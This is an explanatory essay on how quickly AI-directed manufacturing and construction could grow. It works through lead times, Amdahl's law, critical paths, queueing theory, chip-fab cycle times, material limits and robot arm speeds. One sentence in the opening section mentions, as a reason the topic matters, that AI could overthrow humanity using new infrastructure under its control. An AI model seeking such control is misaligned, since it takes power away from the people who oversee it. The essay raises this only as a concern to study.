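# How fast AI-directed machines could manufacture and build, and which delays would remain

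## What takes time in the physical world, and what AI direction changes

AI systems could take over the designing, planning and supervising that people now do in manufacturing and construction, and robots under AI control could later do the manual work as well. The question is how quickly factories, machines and buildings could be built at each stage. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the fastest scenario an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more and better automated factories, which then do the same. They label their text a rough research note. It was published by Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

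Writers on the subject mostly assume very capable AI and ask what would follow, leaving aside whether and when it will arrive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the kind of system they have in mind in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, run as millions of copies, and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

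Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note gives four reasons why the speed of industrial expansion matters. First, some research needs physical equipment for experiments, so it may not accelerate until somebody has built that equipment. Second, a country that leads in AI and robotics could turn a fast expansion into a decisive economic and military advantage. Damon Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, provided the rival began at the same size. Third, many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity depend on new infrastructure under AI control, and faster building would bring that danger forward. Fourth, more industry means more energy and chips, and therefore more AI.

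### Lead time and throughput

In 2025 the average new single-family house in the United States took 8.8 months from permit to completion, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026). Work began 1.4 months after the permit, and construction took the other 7.4 months. The 8.8 months is a lead time, meaning the time from starting a job to finishing it, regardless of how many jobs are under way at once.

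Throughput is the number of units finished per unit of time. Although a single American house takes 8.8 months, builders completed about a million single-family houses in 2025, or about one every half minute. (The annual figure in FRED's *New Privately-Owned Housing Units Completed* (2026) is 12 million because it adds up twelve monthly readings, each already expressed as a yearly rate. Dividing it by twelve gives the correct total.) At 7.4 months of construction each, a million completions a year means about 620,000 houses were under construction at any one time.

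Suppose a builder acquires ten thousand robots, that ten of them can usefully work on one house, and that they work no faster than today's crews. The builder can have a thousand houses going at once and, with staggered starts, will eventually finish about 135 a month. The first house still takes 7.4 months. Another ten thousand robots would double the monthly total but would not finish the first house any sooner. To do that, the builder has to shorten what planners call the critical path, the slowest chain of steps that must follow one another, such as foundation before frame and frame before roof.

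A forecast that AI will raise a country's output tenfold is about throughput and does not predict how soon the first new factory will open.

### What better direction can and cannot change

Much of a project's lead time is spent not on physical work but on drawing, comparing bids, looking for missing deliveries and waiting for answers. AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed could shrink most of that to very little. It could also save time by improving coordination. Davidson and Hadshar, in the Forethought note, imagine manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI system can advise each of them in real time and adjust the plan for the whole project as it goes. The same monitoring should catch some errors early, such as a misplaced pipe, before they are covered up and finished work has to be redone.

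American building sites also sit idle for most of the week. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first part of a technical series giving the calculations behind Binder's article, uses a figure of 40 working hours a week for American construction. A week has 168 hours, so a site's utilisation (the share of available hours in which equipment is working) is about 24%. Using the remaining hours takes robots or night shifts as well as a better schedule, but much of the gap is due to how the work is organised.

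Some evidence suggests that today's lead times contain a good deal of slack. The average American house took about 1.6 months longer to build in 2025 than in 2015, and the National Association of Home Builders suggests stricter regulation and a shortage of skilled labour as possible reasons. Build times vary even more by region, from 7.6 months in the South Atlantic states to 13.5 in New England. Winters and the mix of houses presumably explain part of that variation, but probably not all of it.

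AI direction does not remove the limits set by mass, heat, reaction rates and distance. A crane needs the same force to lift a beam whether a person or an AI plans the lift. Warming a tonne of water by 60 °C takes about 250 megajoules, so a 10-kilowatt heater needs about seven hours, and better control of the heater will not shorten that. Temperature, concentration and catalysts set the pace of a chemical reaction. A lorry that averages 80 km/h needs twelve and a half hours to cover 1,000 km.

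Amodei, whose company sells AI, puts the "speed of the outside world" first on his list of things that limit what intelligence can achieve. He notes that cells, animals, hardware and materials run at their own rates, and that some experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. He adds that a constraint that is hard in the short run may soften later, since AI could invent a faster method or help build a better instrument.

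The heater shows why that qualification is needed. A 100-kilowatt model does the seven-hour job in 42 minutes, so buying better equipment can shorten a delay that thinking alone could not remove. Other delays need a new technology, such as a catalyst that nobody has found yet, and a few come from physical laws with no known way around them. An estimate of how fast AI-directed industry could move has to sort delays by what would shorten them, because AI removes some directly, shortens others only after somebody has paid for equipment or research, and does not affect the rest.

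### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers met the arithmetic of partial speed-ups in the 1960s, when they were arguing about whether to build machines out of many processors. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were data housekeeping, and that this work appeared to be sequential. He reckoned that the overhead alone would hold a parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate, even after engineers had trimmed it. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

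speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

where f is the fraction of the original time that can go faster and S is how many times faster it goes. It follows from adding up what is left. A job of length T keeps its untouched part, (1 − f)T, and the accelerated part shrinks from fT to fT/S.

Suppose a project takes 18 months, which is close to the average for an American apartment building. *Shorter Apartment Construction Time in 2025* (National Association of Home Builders, 2026) gives an average of 18.9 months from permit to completion in 2025. Suppose also that 40% of those 18 months, or 7.2 months, is spent making decisions and waiting for them.

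| Decisions made faster by a factor of | Months spent on decisions | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as now) | 7.2 | 18.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 11.5 | 1.56 |
| 90 | 0.08 | 10.9 | 1.65 |
| No limit | 0 | 10.8 | 1.67 |

The project never takes less than 10.8 months, however fast the AI thinks. Most of the gain comes from making the AI ten times faster, and going from there to infinitely fast saves about three more weeks. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Karthik Duraisamy (2025) uses the same numbers as the 90-fold row to argue that very powerful AI would relieve only some of the bottlenecks in science. The other bottlenecks he lists include laboratories, factories and proving that something is safe.

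The 40% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 20% the maximum speed-up is 1.25 times, and at 80% it is 5 times. Decision time counts toward f only if it lies on the critical path. If the architect chooses the interior fittings while the foundations cure, making that choice instantly saves nothing. Some of the other 10.8 months also belongs in f, even though it isn't thinking time, because better direction could fill idle nights, prevent rework or produce a design with fewer steps. Apartment buildings averaged 12 months in 2013, nearly seven fewer than in 2025. The buildings may have changed in the meantime, but I would be surprised if the physics of construction explained a gap of that size.

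John Gustafson, who worked on a machine with many processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1980s, raised a different objection to Amdahl's argument. He argued that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem, so engineers should measure the speed-up by letting the problem grow with the number of processors. If a parallel machine with N processors spends a share s of its time on sequential work and a share p on parallel work, a single processor would take s + pN times as long to do the same job.

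In building, Amdahl's formula applies to lead time, which is how long the first unit takes, and Gustafson's applies to throughput, which is how much a larger workforce can finish in the same period. If a housing estate has one shared design and approval stage of 7.2 months, and a thousand crews then each build one house in 10.8 months, all thousand houses are ready at month 18. A single crew would need about 900 years to build them, so the scaled speed-up is roughly 600, but nobody moves in earlier than if the developer had built only one house.

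Economists study a version of this problem in whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the term "weak links" for what restrains growth as automation spreads. They describe their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, as very preliminary.

### Growth rates and doubling times

When machines make more machines, the quantity of interest is no longer the length of one project but the growth of a whole stock of equipment. If a stock K grows steadily at rate g per year, then after t years it has reached K × e^(gt). It has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, which gives

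doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g years

A rate of 0.69 therefore means doubling every year, 0.35 means every two years, and 0.10 about every seven.

g is a continuous rate, but newspapers and many economists quote the increase over twelve months, and the two are easy to confuse. A continuous rate of 0.59 per year, one of the results in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, corresponds to a doubling time of 1.2 years and an annual increase of about 80%. An economy that grows 30% each year has a continuous rate of 0.26 and doubles in about 2.6 years.

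Lead times slow growth because a factory contributes nothing until it opens. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that the ultimate limit on speed is the shortest time in which anyone could build a complete production loop of solar panels, chip factories and robots. The loop time can differ from the doubling time, since one round of the loop may produce more or less than one copy of itself, but a longer loop means slower growth.

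### Five assumptions behind every estimate

A doubling time means little until its author has declared five things.

- Technology. The estimate may hold production methods as they are today or let them improve. This makes a difference even without new science. Once nobody works in a mine, for instance, the mining company can stop paying for staff lunches, management offices and vehicles with driver's cabs, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* works through savings of that kind.
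- The starting stock of machines. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and a great many restaurants and shops. In the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the share of national income that investors divert into automated industry moves the date of the first doubling but has no effect on the long-run rate.
- How capable the robots are. Many calculations assume full automation, in which machines do every task in production, including making more machines. Falling slightly short may cost less than one would think. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could move over. That does rely on their being able and willing to do so.
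- How much output goes back into growth. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, whereas the fastest theoretical rates require an economy to reinvest everything.
- Which human permissions apply. Planning consent, safety rules and outright bans can all add time. Binder doubts that restraint would last, and the summary of his interview in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* gives competition as the reason. Even if he is right about that, a permit that takes a year still holds up the factory that needs it.

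Published estimates of doubling time range from years to days mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the items on this list. 80,000 Hours reports that the research group Epoch AI got the 30% annual growth above, or 2.6 years per doubling, by putting a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 into a standard growth model. Binder gets roughly one year from national accounts, assuming full automation, 2017 production methods and no consumption. Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note gives about a year for today's physical technology run by abundant AI, and days or weeks for machines at the limit of what technology could ever allow.

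## Splitting a job into steps and finding those that cannot be shortened

A recorded duration, such as the 7.4 months of construction for an American house, includes much besides physical work. To find out how much of that time could be eliminated, an analyst can break the job down in five stages.

1. List the steps and how long each one took.
2. Write down which steps must finish before each one can start.
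3. Find the critical path. Working forward from the beginning, start each step when the last of its predecessors finishes, then trace back from the end through those last-finishing predecessors. Every step off that path has slack, which is the number of days it can slip without delaying the end.
4. Split each duration into deciding, waiting and working.
5. Set a floor for the working part, meaning the shortest time it can take under stated assumptions. Then put the shorter durations back into the list and look for the critical path again, because it may have moved.

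James Kelley of Remington Rand and Morgan Walker of DuPont developed the core of this method, critical path analysis, in the late 1950s. Suppose a company wants to install one large machine in a new workshop. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Step | Must follow | Total days | Deciding | Waiting | Working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design and approve | – | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| B. Dig and pour the foundation | A | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
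| C. Let the foundation harden | B | 28 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| D. Build the machine | A | 60 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| E. Ship the machine | D | 35 | 0 | 8 | 27 |
| F. Lay the power supply | A | 30 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| G. Install the machine | C, E, F | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| H. Test it | G | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The critical path runs through design, building the machine, shipping, installation and testing, and takes 123 days. The foundation is ready on day 58 and the power supply on day 50, but the machine does not arrive until day 115.

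If AI direction removed all the deciding and waiting, the job would take 42 days, including 27 for shipping. Flying the machine in would take one day, but would cut the total only to 37 days because the job would then have to wait for the foundation, which takes 32 days. Also using a cement that hardens in three days would cut the total to 16 days. The cement alone would save no time, because the job would still have to wait for the machine to arrive.

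The floor in the fifth stage depends on what limits the work. For a heating step, the limit is usually the heater's power or how fast heat spreads through the part. For a handling step, it is how fast a robot can move. The analyst calculates the floor from that limit and names the equipment assumed, because a more powerful heater or a faster robot would lower the floor. It also helps to look up the fastest recorded time, since a calculated floor above it must be wrong.

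Splitting a job's duration into waiting and work is easy when machines log the start and end of every operation. Without such a log, an analyst can ask how long the supplier takes to fill its most urgent orders, which skip most of the queue but still go through all the work.

### Why jobs wait

The workshop example removes 45 days of waiting at the machine-builder's plant and assumes that this costs nothing. The actual cost depends on why the job was waiting. Some jobs wait because nobody has noticed that they are ready, and AI could fix that at almost no cost. Others wait because the equipment is busy with another customer's order.

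Little's law connects the length of the wait to the amount of unfinished work in a factory:

work in progress = throughput × lead time

Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017) illustrates the law with a chip factory that holds 12,000 lots of wafers and processes 4,000 a month, so its lead time is three months. The estimate of 620,000 American houses under construction uses the same formula. The law holds for long-run averages, provided jobs leave about as fast as they arrive, and it requires no information about what happens inside the factory. An outsider who knows a firm's output and its stock of half-finished goods can therefore estimate a lead time that the firm does not publish. To halve its lead time at constant output, a factory must halve the amount of unfinished work on its floor.

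Factories let work pile up to keep expensive machines busy. If jobs arrive at random and take random amounts of time, the average wait at a single machine is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average working time, where ρ is the machine's utilisation.

| Utilisation | Average wait, as a multiple of working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The wait grows so steeply because a machine cannot save its idle time for later. When several jobs arrive together, it has only its small margin of spare capacity to catch up. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated gives the example of a bank counter that can serve 1.875 customers a minute while 1.8 a minute arrive. Once a queue has formed, it shrinks by one person every 13 minutes.

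Randomness matters as much as utilisation. Kingman's formula, an approximation that covers less random cases too, is

wait ÷ working time ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2

where c_a measures how irregularly jobs arrive and c_s how much their working times vary. Each is a standard deviation divided by its mean. Both equal 1 in the fully random case, which gives the table above. If both were zero, jobs would arrive like bottles on a filling line and nothing would wait, even at 95% utilisation.

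A factory can therefore shorten its queues by reducing irregularity or by adding capacity. At a machine with 90% utilisation, the average job waits nine times as long as the work takes. Halving both kinds of irregularity cuts the wait to 2.25 times the working time. Getting the same result by adding capacity alone would require about 30% more, which costs money. AI direction could plausibly reduce irregularity a lot by releasing jobs more evenly and spotting failing parts before they break. Breakdowns are the hard part, because a rare long stoppage adds a great deal of variation even if the machine runs steadily the rest of the time.

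Anyone forecasting industrial growth therefore cannot assume both that every machine runs nearly all the time and that no job waits for a machine, unless production is almost perfectly regular.

### A silicon wafer in a chip factory

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds many chips at once, one layer at a time. For each layer, machines typically coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and project a pattern onto it, then etch, deposit or implant material, and finally clean and inspect the result. Wafers usually move in lots of 25 and return to the same kinds of machine dozens of times. The Semiconductor Industry Association, as quoted by EmbeddedRelated, says that a wafer can need up to 1,400 steps and that processing takes about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks.

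Chipmakers rarely publish how those weeks divide up, and the most complete breakdown comes from SMT2020, a simulated factory designed to resemble a modern plant. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) used it to test an AI scheduler. That paper gives every product at least 500 steps, whereas *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) gives a range of 242 to 583 for the same simulated factory. Product 3 has the longest theoretical time of the ten products, so it probably has close to 583 steps. The times below are for product 3 in the version of the factory that makes large volumes of two products.

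| Product 3 | Days | Days above theoretical | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical time | 24.75 | 0 | 0% |
| Top-priority lot, standard rule | 33.9 | 9.1 | 27% |
| Ordinary lot, AI scheduler | 63.7 | 39.0 | 61% |
| Ordinary lot, standard rule | 90.8 | 66.0 | 73% |

An ordinary lot takes 13 weeks to finish, of which three and a half are processing. Nearly all the rest is queueing, since a top-priority lot goes through the same steps on the same machines in under five weeks. Even the top-priority lot is delayed nine days, presumably because machines break down or are busy when it arrives.

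The factory cannot speed up every lot by giving them all top priority, because priority only helps a lot overtake others. By Little's law, cutting every lot's time to 34 days at the same output would require 63% less work in progress, which takes extra machines or much more regular production.

The AI scheduler saves an ordinary lot 27 days without any new equipment. It is a small neural network that ranks the waiting lots whenever a machine becomes free. The rules it replaces already run on computers and take seconds, so the saving comes almost entirely from better decisions rather than faster ones.

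Tassel and colleagues also report less encouraging results. In a second version of the factory, with ten products in smaller volumes, the AI scheduler made ordinary lots of one product slower, at 41.6 days instead of 31.3. Queues were also still growing when the six-month simulation ended. Over a full year, product 3 averaged 100.5 days under the standard rule and 79.9 with the AI, so the saving shrank from 30% to about 20%. Favouring short jobs can also make a scheduler's results look better than they are. One simple rule of that kind cut the time for the factory's other main product from 51 days to 29 but raised the time for product 3 to 110.

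Measurements from a working factory show a similar split. Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, analysed logs of 22 lots that passed through a Seagate production line in the summer of 2025. The median route had 646 steps. Lots took 23.4 days on average, and that time divided into

- 4.7 days of processing (20.2%)
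- 6.7 days of queueing (28.8%)
- 11.9 days of other unproductive time (51.0%), a category that includes transport, loading, holds and rework.

The quickest lot took 9.8 days and the slowest 45.7. Twenty-two lots is a small sample, and the logs average only 494 entries per lot, so some lots may have followed shorter routes or have incomplete records. Still, total time was about five times processing time, the top of the three-to-five range that EmbeddedRelated calls typical for the industry. The ratio in the simulated factory is 3.7.

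The delay at Seagate is spread across many steps. Rahman and colleagues estimate that halving the wait at the worst step would shorten the average lot's time by 7.2%, and that improving the worst five would shorten it by about 19%. The worst step also changed during the two months, from depositing insulating layers to inspection. Buying one more machine would not have solved the problem, but a scheduler that monitors the whole line might reduce the delay more.

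#### Is the processing time a floor?

The 24.75 days are a minimum only if wafers keep travelling in the usual lots. Robert Leachman, a professor of industrial engineering at Berkeley, points out in Semiconductor Engineering that a wafer may need one minute in the patterning machine, while its lot takes 45 minutes to go through. Each wafer spends most of the time logged as processing waiting for the others in its lot.

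Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker founded in 2022, wants to remove that delay by processing every wafer individually. According to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025), the company promises to make its most advanced chips in 50 days, compared with a typical 120, and to fill urgent orders in 15 days. The 15 days are well below the theoretical time in the simulation, even though Rapidus's chip is probably more complicated than the simulated one.

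Rapidus does not plan mass production until 2027, and Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* describes the company's figures as targets not yet confirmed by testing. The baseline also varies. Kazunari Ishimaru writes in a conference abstract on the method that a wafer now takes nearly six months, well over 120 days. The best evidence in the company's favour is that it had working transistors 12 days after its first lot entered the factory, as Converge Digest (2025) reported, though a test transistor needs fewer layers than a finished chip.

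A machine that handles one wafer at a time generally processes fewer per hour than one that handles a batch, and Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* adds that the equipment is more complex and expensive. A factory could also approach the processing time by leaving its machines idle much of the day, as Michael Lercel of the equipment maker ASML notes in Semiconductor Engineering. Owners avoid this because the machines cost so much.

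New technology can remove steps. Lercel, whose company makes extreme ultraviolet patterning machines, expected them to save at least a month on the generation of chips then coming into production, because they can replace several exposures with one.

### Steps set by materials

Queues can in principle shrink to nothing. Other steps take a certain time because of how a material conducts heat, reacts or grows.

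#### Heat

Heat takes a time of order L²/α to cross a thickness L, where α is the material's thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly temperature changes spread through it. If one face of a slab is held at a new temperature and the back is insulated, the back completes about nine-tenths of the temperature change in that time. For steel, α is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, so heat takes about 14 minutes to cross 10 cm. For concrete, α is nearer 10⁻⁶ m²/s, and crossing 50 cm takes about three days.

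Doubling the thickness of a part quadruples the time needed to heat it through, because twice as much material needs heating and the heat has twice as far to travel. A hotter furnace shortens that time, but if it is too hot, it damages the surface while the middle is still cold.

By the same square law, a plate half as thick takes a quarter of the time, and so does the original plate if heat enters from both sides instead of one. A designer can sometimes replace one thick part with several thin ones, though this adds joints and may reduce strength. Cooling pipes also shorten the distance heat must travel. A concrete block 10 m thick that cools only through its two faces needs about 290 days by this formula. With cold-water pipes every 1.5 m, all of the concrete is within 75 cm of a cooled surface, and the time drops to about a week. The builder must pay for the pipes and refrigeration, and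 the pipes stay in the concrete.

#### Concrete

Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water. Engineers usually specify its strength at 28 days, a testing convention, but ordinary concrete at about 20 °C typically reaches about two-thirds of that strength in a week. Builders can often load a foundation much earlier than 28 days if it will carry little weight at first.

Builders have several ways to go faster.

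- Warmth speeds up the reaction. Factories that cast concrete parts commonly heat them and empty the moulds within a day. This takes energy, and too much heat can crack the concrete or weaken it later.
- Rapid-hardening cements can carry useful loads within hours. They cost more and leave the crew less time to place and finish the concrete.
- Prefabrication lets the parts harden elsewhere while another crew digs the foundations. The reaction takes just as long but drops off the critical path. In exchange the builder needs lorries, cranes and good joints.
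- A steel frame avoids most of the hardening time above ground, although it still usually stands on a concrete foundation.

#### Refining metal

Copper refineries purify the metal by dissolving impure plates in acid and depositing pure copper on new ones with an electric current. At a typical current of 300 amperes per square metre, the deposit thickens by just under a millimetre a day, so a 7 mm layer takes about a week.

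Doubling the current would double the rate, but above a certain current the copper grows in rough spikes that trap impurities and short-circuit the cell. Taking the plates out at half the thickness would halve the time per plate and double the handling, which robots would make cheaper. The tank's output would stay the same, as long as changing plates takes little time.

Aluminium can replace copper in many cables, but an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses. Aluminium smelters use a lot of electricity and commonly tap metal from their cells about once a day.

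#### Growing crystals

Silicon wafers start as a single crystal, which a machine pulls slowly out of molten silicon. At a millimetre a minute, pulling a two-metre crystal takes 33 hours, not counting the time to melt the silicon and cool the crystal. Silicon gives off heat as it freezes, and much of that heat has to escape through the crystal. If the machine pulls too fast, the crystal develops defects.

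Silicon carbide, a tougher semiconductor used in power electronics, grows from vapour at a few tenths of a millimetre an hour. At 0.3 mm an hour, a crystal 3 cm long takes about four days to grow.

Running more furnaces raises throughput but doesn't shorten these times. Shorter crystals finish sooner but waste more material at the ends. Solar panel makers can avoid single crystals by casting silicon in blocks or depositing thin films, though the panels are usually somewhat less efficient. Power converters can use ordinary silicon switches instead of silicon carbide ones, but the silicon ones switch more slowly and need a heavier transformer.

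Keeping stock is often the simplest way to avoid waiting for a slow step. A chip factory with blank wafers in its store does not have to wait for crystals to grow. But somebody has to pay for the stock in advance and predict what the factory will need, and the stock has to grow with the factory.

#### Freight

The sea route from Shanghai to Rotterdam through the Suez Canal is about 19,500 km. A container ship averaging 30 km/h covers it in 27 days, not counting time in port. A cargo plane needs about half a day in the air, but it uses on the order of a hundred times as much energy per tonne and cannot carry the heaviest machines. A faster ship would save some time but burn much more fuel, because water resistance rises steeply with speed.

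Moving the supplier to within a day's drive removes most of the journey, but it requires a second factory, which may be smaller and less efficient than the first or further from its raw materials. For small parts, the buyer can instead send the design and have somebody make the part where it is needed, if the right machine and material are there.

A long voyage delays the first delivery but does not limit the flow afterwards. By Little's law, a plant that receives 100 tonnes a day over a 27-day route always has 2,700 tonnes at sea. Keeping that much in transit is costly, but the plant can run at full speed once the first ship has arrived.

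### Two common errors

A job's minimum duration can be much shorter than its current one, but estimates often treat them as the same, for example by assuming that no chip can arrive in under 12 weeks because a wafer now takes that long. In the simulated factory, this mistake puts the minimum at 91 days, although urgent lots already finish in 34. The difference can be proportionally larger. A production engineer at the computer maker Commodore, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, recalled that its chip plant normally took a few weeks in the early 1980s but could do the job in four days in an emergency. Those chips had far fewer layers than modern ones, but both times refer to the same plant.

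An estimate with this error usually uses an industry average as the minimum. It includes no thickness, temperature, distance or equipment from which a reader could recalculate the figure. A quick check is to find out whether any customer already pays to get the thing faster.

The other error is to add up steps that could run in parallel. The workshop's steps total 191 days, although the job takes 123. Without the deciding and waiting, the steps total 80 days, although the job would take 42. An estimate made this way doesn't list which steps depend on which, and its total grows with the number of parts, so a machine with twice as many components seems to take twice as long to build. The total may also be longer than similar real projects have taken.

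Adding up the savings from each step overstates the total in the same way. Flying the machine in takes 26 days off shipping, and fast cement takes 25 days off hardening. Because the steps overlap, the two changes together shorten the 42-day job by 26 days, not 51.

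## How fast robots can move and handle things

In assembly, packing and machine loading, much of the working time goes to picking up, carrying and putting down objects. The minimum time for these steps depends on how quickly a machine can accelerate the load.

### The shortest possible move

A load that starts and ends at rest covers a distance d soonest if the robot accelerates it as hard as it can for the first half and brakes equally hard for the second. At acceleration a, the first half takes √(d/a), because d/2 = ½at². Braking takes just as long, so

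t = 2√(d/a)

The table applies this to a 5 kg load that moves half a metre sideways.

| Peak acceleration | Time | Top speed | Energy at top speed | Average power while accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | 0.45 s | 2.2 m/s | 12.5 J | 56 W |
| 100 m/s² | 0.14 s | 7.1 m/s | 125 J | 1,770 W |

An acceleration of 10 m/s² is about that of a falling stone. Raising it tenfold makes the move 3.2 times as fast but takes about 32 times the power. The load reaches 3.2 times the speed and so has ten times the kinetic energy, which the motor must deliver in less than a third of the time. For a load of mass m, the average power while accelerating is

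P = 4md²/t³

so halving the time takes eight times the power.

These figures leave out the arm, which often weighs several times as much as its load. An arm that added 20 kg of moving mass would multiply both power figures by five. Output rises less than speed does. If the robot must return empty for the next item and spends half a second gripping and releasing each one, the full cycle falls from 1.4 seconds to 0.8, so output less than doubles.

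### What limits a real arm

A robot arm bends slightly as it brakes, then swings about its stopping point. If it vibrates ten times a second and loses a quarter of its swing each time, the swing takes more than a second to shrink to a fiftieth of its original size, which is longer than either move in the table. A stiffer arm settles sooner but usually weighs more. Software can remove much of the delay by timing the acceleration so that later pushes cancel the vibration from earlier ones, which adds about 0.05 seconds to a move for this arm.

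Speeding up some parts of a motion more than others also helps. In a simulation in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), a robot that did this ran 2.4 times as fast as normal, with 24% lower peak speed and 52% lower jerk than one that ran everything 2.5 times as fast. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk tends to make an arm vibrate.

The gripper also has to keep the load from slipping. Suppose two rubber pads squeeze the 5 kg load from either side, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and the load can slip along both. At 10 m/s², each pad must press with about 70 newtons. At 100 m/s², each must press with about 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50 kg person, which would crush many cardboard boxes. The range of workable grip forces is even narrower for soft materials. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory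 floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, where too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to pick it up.

Motor heating also limits acceleration. A motor's current is proportional to the force it produces, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so ten times the acceleration produces a hundred times as much heat per second. A motor that can barely sustain the lower acceleration all day could run at the higher one only about 1% of the time. A larger motor solves the problem, but if it sits in a joint, the arm has to carry the extra weight.

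Sensing takes time too. The humanoid robots of Figure AI, a Californian company, run on two neural networks. One interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and the other sends commands to the joints 200 times a second, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). At 7.1 m/s, a hand travels 3.5 cm between two joint commands, and the whole 0.14-second move would take about as long as one update of the scene network. A robot moving that fast must predict where things will be, or slow down before it touches them.

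Cutting and welding also have speed limits. According to Taylor's tool-life equation, a rule of thumb in machining, the life of a typical carbide cutting edge falls with roughly the fourth power of cutting speed. Cutting 20% faster halves the tool's life, and cutting twice as fast reduces it to a sixteenth. Higher speeds are worthwhile when tools are cheap and quick to change. A weld needs a certain amount of heat per centimetre, so welding twice as fast takes about twice the power. Above some speed, the molten metal no longer fills the joint evenly.

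#### Speed limits near people

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has long limited a robot's tool to 250 millimetres a second when a technician controls it manually at reduced speed. At that limit, the half-metre move takes just over two seconds, however powerful the motor is.

The 2025 edition also covers robots that share a space with workers. Such a robot may track people and stop before they come within reach, or move gently enough that a collision stays below set limits on force and pressure. If a robot takes half a second to detect a person and stop, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so the robot has to begin stopping when the person is further away than that.

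Legged robots are harder to make safe, because one that loses power may fall on somebody. Agility Robotics' September 2026 announcement, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, describes a humanoid that steers around people and stops or sits down when they come too close. The company is helping to write ISO 25785-1, the first international safety standard for humanoids. A factory with nobody inside could drop these limits, though it would still need to keep its machines from damaging one another.

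### Measured speeds

Fixed machines that repeat one motion are already very fast. Manufacturers commonly rate delta robots, whose light arms hang from motors on an overhead frame, at two or three picks a second for small items. They commonly rate circuit-board assembly machines at tens of thousands of components an hour. These ratings assume short moves and parts that arrive in set positions. Binder points out that industrial arms could not see, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost.

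#### Arms that learn from demonstrations

Robots that handle varied objects are much slower. Many of them run a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. To teach one a task, somebody operates the robot remotely hundreds of times and then trains the network on the recordings, as a researcher explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) notes that operators work slowly to avoid mistakes, and the network learns their pace along with the task.

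Playing a robot's movements back faster often fails. When *Flash ALOHA* (2026) doubled the rate at which robot arms carried out their commands, the arms jumped between one batch of movements and the next and often skipped critical steps.

Adjusting the recordings before training works better. In tests reported in *RePace* (2026), a Franka research arm took 41.6 seconds on average to stack cups. After retraining on sped-up recordings, it took 21.4 seconds and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, down from 23. Its time for putting a chicken (presumably a toy) on a plate fell from 23.8 seconds to 14.8, with 19 successes instead of 20. A person could move the chicken in two or three seconds.

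The gain in speed is large, but 32 attempts are too few to measure reliability precisely. In *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, NVIDIA calculates that a robot with a 90% success rate over 70 attempts could have a true rate between about 80% and 96%. For 22 successes out of 32, the same method gives a range of roughly 50% to 84%.

With practice, a robot can become faster than the people who taught it. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) had arms at the robotics company Physical Intelligence practise the most delicate part of four tasks, such as plugging in an Ethernet cable. Before practice, the arm tended to approach the socket, back off, readjust and try again. Afterwards, it usually pushed the plug straight in, and half of its insertions were faster than every demonstration by expert operators. Xu and colleagues report that practice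 sped up this part of the work about threefold, although one of their comparisons for the Ethernet task shows only a twofold gain.

The delicate phases lasted 5 to 20 seconds in tasks of 30 to 120 seconds, or about a sixth of the total. By Amdahl's law, tripling the speed of these phases shortens the whole task by only 11%. Better reliability helped more, as success at driving a screw rose from 20% to 65%, which more than triples the number of screws driven successfully per attempt.

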